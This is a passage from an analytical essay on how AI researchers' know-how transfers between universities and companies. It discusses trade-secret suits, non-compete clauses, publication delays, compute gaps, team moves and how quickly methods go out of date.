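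The effect of a professor's knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of her reputation. An investor who can't judge a neural network may rely on a famous researcher's recommendation, which would carry weight in any city. If a deep-learning professor left a leading department, students would then have more trouble raising money, even if they had learned just as much from someone else.

Still, lost knowledge seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the result. The coefficient for deep-learning professors is about −9, compared with −1.5 for other AI professors, and for much of the period few people could teach deep learning well. It also makes sense that advanced students, who work closely with professors, lost more than undergraduates in large introductory classes.

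These students had access to papers and free software throughout, and to many online courses in the later years. If codified knowledge had been enough, losing a professor should have made little difference to what they could do. So some of what they missed was probably tacit, such as an experienced person's opinion on whether an idea would work. But part of it may have been an ordinary advanced course that nobody else was ready to teach, and the study cannot show how much.

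### What may make up for the losses

AI research in universities has grown despite the departures, because universities trained newcomers faster than they lost people. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 3,800 academic AI researchers in the United States at the start of their study period and 12,000 at the end. The number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

Headcounts, however, don't measure experience. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think this was probably because a growing share were doctoral students and part-time teachers. Twelve thousand researchers may have less to teach one another if fewer of them are senior. Hiring an experienced replacement from another university moves the loss to that university.

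Universities had four to six years to replace the departing professors before the affected students graduated, yet those students still founded fewer companies, which suggests that hiring did not fully make up for the loss. The estimated drop in start-ups therefore already accounts for any replacements the universities hired. A similar departure might do less damage today, because deep learning is now a standard subject with many more qualified teachers. But a professor who knows something newer and rarer would be as hard to replace as a deep-learning specialist was in 2012.

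Researchers may also achieve more at a company. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis found that over about a decade, company papers on AI consistently had more impact than university papers. This could be because companies hire many successful academics, and Färber and Tampakis leave open how much of the difference such hiring explains. But they point out that researchers in the 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues were temporarily cited more after joining a company. This suggests that working at the company helped, perhaps by giving them more computing power or a larger audience.

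Keeping every researcher in universities could also hold back research. Some work needs thousands of chips, and a researcher without them may write more papers but find out less. No type of team that Liang and colleagues studied led on both originality and influence. This supports having strong researchers in both universities and companies, but it doesn't show how many each should have.

Companies also share much of their work with the public. Industry's share of AI papers in the American data rose from 27 to 32 percent between 2001 and 2019, though its share of researchers rose much more, from 48 to 68 percent. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and students could use it without knowing anyone at Google. Free tools such as PyTorch have probably saved university researchers more work than most individual professors could. A fair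 account of what the public loses would subtract these benefits, but none of the four studies estimates their value.

The tools and models that companies release are hard to value, because they benefit people who never cite them and nobody knows which tools universities would have built if their researchers had stayed. Releases also can't replace everything a professor does. A student can download a trained model, but she still needs someone to look at her results and tell her if she is working on the wrong problem.

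## When a move transfers little

A university can lose a professor's know-how without her new employer gaining it. A transfer has four steps, from the researcher acquiring the know-how to her new colleagues learning it, and it can fail at any of them. A contract can stop her from moving or from using what she knows. Her new employer may lack the equipment or people she relied on, or her new colleagues may see no reason to change. Removing one obstacle may therefore achieve little if another remains.

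### What the law forbids

Companies have several legal tools to use against departing staff:

- A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to disclose or misuse certain information. It normally continues after she leaves, but it doesn't restrict where she works.
- Trade-secret law applies even without such a contract. It forbids people to take, use or disclose a secret improperly, provided that the information is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made a reasonable effort to protect it.
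- A non-compete clause forbids her to join or start a rival business for a set period, however discreet she is.

Courts in the United States and Britain usually treat a worker's general skill and experience as her own, since she could hardly earn a living without them. In 1986 the English Court of Appeal ruled in the case of a sales manager who had left a poultry company, Faccenda Chicken, and started a rival that sold from vans in the same area. He knew Faccenda's customers, delivery routes and prices, and the court let him use all of this because none of it was a trade secret.

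Tacit knowledge is somewhat harder to sue over because it is difficult to describe. A company suing over a trade secret has to tell the court what the secret is, and California requires it to do so with reasonable precision before it can demand the other side's documents. Few companies could be that precise about how an engineer senses that a training run is failing.

An engineer can break trade secret law without copying a file, for example by reciting the settings of an unreleased model from memory. American law can also protect the results of failed research. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive work proving that a process will not work. A researcher may therefore have to keep her failed results from a new employer.

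The best-known case is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left in January 2016 and started a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber agreed to buy that August. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors the cars use to measure distance. The companies settled a few days into the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo about $245 million in Uber stock and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, an internal progress report, and received a presidential pardon before starting his prison sentence.

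The files made this case possible. Levandowski had also spent years learning to build self-driving cars, and he could legally have taken most of that experience to Uber if he had left the files behind.

A more recent suit lacked evidence that the new employer had obtained any secrets, and it failed. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a claim by Elon Musk's company xAI that OpenAI had stolen secrets about its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint focused on a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was behind in training techniques that Li understood. Lin wrote that a ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She dismissed the claim with prejudice,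 so xAI cannot file it again. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI is still in court. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees had taken confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). By August, Apple suspected at least 11 more former employees (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI countersued in November, saying that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple was trying to intimidate others (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026).

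That dispute is about devices, not AI research, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* see a wider trend of companies turning to trade secret suits because competition for AI engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI technology is limited. Defendants spend time and money even on suits that fail, so the threat of one may keep some researchers from moving and make others say less once they arrive. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI.

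### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete can block more tacit knowledge than secrecy rules do, because it stops a researcher from taking the job at all, and no court has to sort what she knows into secrets and general skill.

Google DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The researchers receive their normal salaries during that time but have no work. The clauses reportedly cover rival companies, so a researcher could presumably go to a university straight away.

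Some of the best evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which had long refused to enforce them. In 1985 its legislature replaced an old law and, apparently without meaning to, removed the ban. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) compared inventors there with inventors in other states that still refused to enforce non-competes. After the change, Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to switch employers than the comparison would predict. The fall was steeper for specialists in narrow technical fields, who, like many AI researchers, would have had trouble finding an employer that wasn't a rival.

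California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Its courts have also rejected the argument, which some other states accept, that a person should be barred from a job because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets in it. Companies there have to rely on secrecy rules instead, and Waymo, xAI and Apple all sued in California.

In Britain, an employer can enforce a non-compete only if it can show that the clause is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). About 5 million employees have one, typically lasting around six months. Many may obey clauses that a court would not enforce, because the loser of a court case generally pays the winner's legal costs.

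This may soon change. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, against non-compete clauses (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). In October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop the clauses from preventing promising start-ups from hiring. He gave no timetable, and financial companies want him to adjust the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted that the government clearly meant to act but had not said how. The autumn Budget added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, so the existing law still applies.

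A ban on non-competes might free fewer researchers than the founders hope. Employers could switch to long notice periods or garden leave, in which departing staff stay on the payroll without working. The founders' letter opposed both. The Department for Business and Trade also warns that some employers might share less information internally, in which case researchers could leave more easily but would know less. Non-competes may also help employees learn more. The department cites a 2019 study that linked average enforcement of non-competes, compared with none, to 14 percent more training in new or better skills.

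### Publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

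A six-month delay in publication makes it harder to move to a university, though it doesn't stop anyone from moving. Hiring committees judge candidates largely by their papers, and a new professor can't easily teach from work that her old employer hasn't released.

The same rules make DeepMind's researchers more attractive to other companies, since less of what they know is in print. The rules may also have encouraged some of them to leave. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the company Zeki Data. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said this decline coincided with the tighter rules, but current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and frustration over Google's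 position in the AI race.

### Missing equipment

Researchers who move from a company to a university usually lose access to most of their compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which covers 500 large AI systems, reports that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, while Stanford's main shared AI system, Marlowe, had 248.

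Plans for 2026 showed a similar gap. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would get access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity running in 2026. Horizon, a University of Texas supercomputer due to open the same year, was to have about 4,000 graphics chips for academics across the country in every field of science. The chips are of different kinds, so the counts allow only a rough comparison.

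Some know-how is useless without a large computing cluster. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3 model. Stanford's Marlowe cluster, which has 248 chips, would take about 14 years to do the same work, so an engineer who knows how to manage such a training run could not do one there.

She would also have fewer problems to solve. If each chip failed as often as in Meta's run, a smaller system would go much longer between failures:

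| Chips in use | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3 hours |
| 248 | 8 days |
| 8 | 8 to 9 months |

A student with eight chips can restart a failed run by hand once or twice a year. She has little reason to learn how to detect and replace a faulty machine within minutes, and hardly any chance to practise.

Other skills work at any scale. A researcher can measure how much results vary by chance, check training data for errors, or compare two methods fairly with eight chips as well as with 8,000. Using chips efficiently is arguably more valuable where they are scarce. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University showed that academics could train a model with a billion parameters on 4 chips in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for 3 days, more than twice as much chip time.

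Companies also need these skills. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. An academic who is good at planning small experiments can therefore be useful at a company immediately, although the company's small experiments may use more chips than her old department owned.

Teaching students is harder when small experiments give misleading results, because students need to see what happens in the large run. They can sometimes do so on borrowed equipment. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, trains on chips that Google makes available to researchers. Its 32-billion-parameter run became unstable after two smooth trials, and its developers learned from a failure that Stanford's Marlowe cluster would have been far too small to produce in a reasonable time.

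### Missing colleagues

Even with the right equipment, a researcher may do worse without the people who used to help her. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied this among stock analysts at American investment banks. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to vote for the best analysts in each industry. Groysberg and colleagues followed about a thousand of the winners from 1988 to 1996 and compared those who changed banks with those who stayed.

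Star analysts who moved fell in the rankings immediately and were still doing worse five years later. The fall was largest for those who went alone or joined a bank with weaker resources. Those who moved to a similar bank recovered after about two years. Those who brought teammates or joined a stronger bank had no significant decline.

This suggests that some of what looked like an individual's talent was collective tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, or good support. But money managers' votes measure reputation as well as skill, and the old bank's clients may forget an analyst who leaves. Banks may also make the effort to hire a whole team only when its leader is exceptional. The size of the effect could be quite different in AI, because an analyst depends on salespeople and clients, whereas an AI researcher depends more on engineers, data and software.

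Uber avoided the problem of missing colleagues by hiring a group that had built robots together for years. In February 2015 it announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Within months it had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, including the director, Tony Stentz, the Wall Street Journal reported. In September 2016 Uber began offering the public rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, with staff behind the wheel in case something went wrong.

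Hiring the group of roboticists did not give Uber everything it needed. It bought Otto in 2016 partly to gain expertise in lidar. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and American investigators later criticised the company's safety culture, which experienced roboticists could not create by themselves. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020 without having launched a driverless service.

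Reuters reported in March 2016 that the joint research planned by Uber and Carnegie Mellon had stalled. Uber had hired many of the people who could have done the university's share. Uber had also given Carnegie Mellon $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships, but a new professor could not quickly replace a team of 40.

Some researchers still move in groups. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, hired about 20 OpenAI staff for a rival company before announcing it, according to Nolan's 2025 article. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. These groups probably kept more of their shared know-how than if their members had gone to separate employers, but nobody has published a comparison.

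### Closed teams

A company can also limit what its researchers learn. Training a large model takes specialists in data, hardware, software, post-training and evaluation. If the teams don't share their methods, a researcher who leaves can explain one part of the work but not how the parts fit together. Her new employer would have to hire from several teams to learn the rest.

Division of labour limits what one researcher can take to a new employer, even without secrecy, because nobody has time to learn everything. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind, according to Nolan's 2026 article. An employer who hired one of them would get a small part of what the group knew.

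Secrecy within a company further reduces what a move can transfer. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could know about sensitive projects. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared space. OpenAI wanted to protect itself from spies, but such rules also limit what employees can learn and take to their next jobs. They can also hurt the company, since staff who can't talk to one another may repeat mistakes that another team has already made.

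A determined person can still learn more than her own part of a project, as Lynn Conway did on IBM's secret supercomputer. But Conway could see the neighbouring work, which a strict need-to-know rule would have prevented.

### Employers that don't learn from recruits

Employers sometimes ignore what a recruit knows. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied when this happens among engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. They used patents to see when the new employers drew on the recruits' earlier knowledge.

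Companies that built mostly on their own earlier inventions learned less from recruits. They learned more when a recruit's expertise was far from their own, and when she worked outside their main area of technology. A company probably already has experts in its main area, with settled methods and the authority to defend them, whereas a newcomer on a side project may be the only person who knows what to do.

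The finding about distant expertise seems to contradict absorptive capacity, which implies that companies learn most easily about things they already partly understand. But a company has little to learn from a recruit who knows the same things as its staff. The best recruit may be someone whose knowledge is new to the company but whose explanations its staff can follow. Song and colleagues' sample may also leave out the worst mismatches, since companies rarely hire engineers in fields they know nothing about.

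Microsoft's speech researchers were an exception to the pattern, because they learned from George Dahl about their core technology. But they were willing to drop much of their earlier work, and a newcomer's expertise probably helps a host only if the host is willing to do the same.

Singh and Agrawal found that many of a new employer's citations to recruits' earlier work come from the recruits' own later inventions. The pattern in Song and colleagues' data could therefore arise partly because recruits in side projects had more freedom to continue their old work.

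Newcomers can also adopt their hosts' habits instead of changing them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared AI papers and their code from academic, company and mixed teams. The mixed teams' research questions and practices were closer to those of companies than to those of universities, although their papers and code were also more successful. If the same happens after a permanent move, a company may gain a productive employee but learn little from her academic background. However, the academics who chose to work with companies may already have preferred that style of research.

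### How quickly know-how goes out of date

Know-how can lose its value before anyone has a chance to apply it. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast better methods were reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. They found that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. After *t* months, the share of the original compute that the best current methods need is therefore

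share = (1/2)^(*t*/8)

Suppose a researcher who knows a company's best training methods leaves and waits out a non-compete. After six months, the best current methods would need only about 59 percent as much compute as hers for the same result, and after twelve months, about 35 percent. DeepMind is willing to pay people not to work for up to a year, which suggests that it expects their knowledge to lose much of its value in that time, though it may also hope to discourage rivals from making offers.

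The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, so the pace may be different now. It is also about methods, and a researcher whose methods are outdated may still understand why they worked and learn the new ones faster than a beginner.

Know-how tied to a particular machine or program seems to become obsolete fastest. Meta automated most of its manual restarts within three years, and speech researchers with plenty of data needed Toronto's pretraining for at most about five years.

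Broader principles last longer. Conway's design rules, for example, still worked when manufacturers began to make smaller parts. A habit such as repeating an experiment before believing its result should stay useful through many generations of AI models. A university would benefit longer from a returning researcher if she taught how she makes decisions rather than which settings her company used last year.

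### Short stays and one-way flows

A short stay may transfer little because the visitor doesn't see enough to understand what matters, or because she leaves before the hosts have learned to work without her. The short stays that worked, such as the sapphire physicists' visits and Patterson's months at DEC, involved people who already knew the subject well enough to recognise what was new to them. A short internship is a riskier way to enter an unfamiliar field, unless the intern joins a group that can answer her questions and returns to one that can use what she learns.

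A long stay at a company can be just as unproductive for the university if the researcher never comes back. When most moves go from universities to companies, each year's recruits bring companies the latest academic ideas, while universities' knowledge of company practice goes out of date. Professors may then know too little about that practice to ask useful questions.

People who leave can still send knowledge back. In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2006), Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale examined the patents of inventors who had moved to another city. Inventors in the old city cited the movers' new patents about 50 percent more often than one would expect if the movers had never lived there. This was presumably because old friends and colleagues had stayed in touch.

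An AI researcher at a secretive company may not be able to do much of this, and her old colleagues may have no new paper of hers to read or model to download. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warned in 2026 that losing researchers to companies with closed models would weaken Western work on open ones, according to 张. Open models matter here because students can examine and modify them without working for the company that made them.

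### Which step each condition blocks

| Condition | Step of transfer it blocks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law | Applying certain knowledge and teaching it to colleagues | Good on what the law forbids; weak on how much know-how it stops |
| Non-compete clauses | Moving to a rival, usually for some months | Strong for inventors in general; little for AI researchers |
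| Publication rules | Moving to a university and teaching there | Weak: mainly press reports about one company |
| Missing equipment | Applying know-how about very large training runs | Strong on the size of the gap; the effect on know-how is mostly inference |
| Missing colleagues | Applying know-how that depended on a team | Fairly strong for stock analysts; only individual cases in AI |
| Closed teams | Acquiring a view of the whole project | Weak: a plausible mechanism and a few reports |
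| Employers set in their ways | Colleagues' learning | Moderate for engineers who patent; weak for AI |
| Ageing | Applying know-how while it is still useful | Moderate on how fast methods improve; weak on how fast judgement ages |
| Short stays | Acquiring know-how, or colleagues' learning | Weak: a few cases, some of them successful |
| One-way flows | Moving back to a university | Good on the direction of moves; weak on what universities fail to learn |
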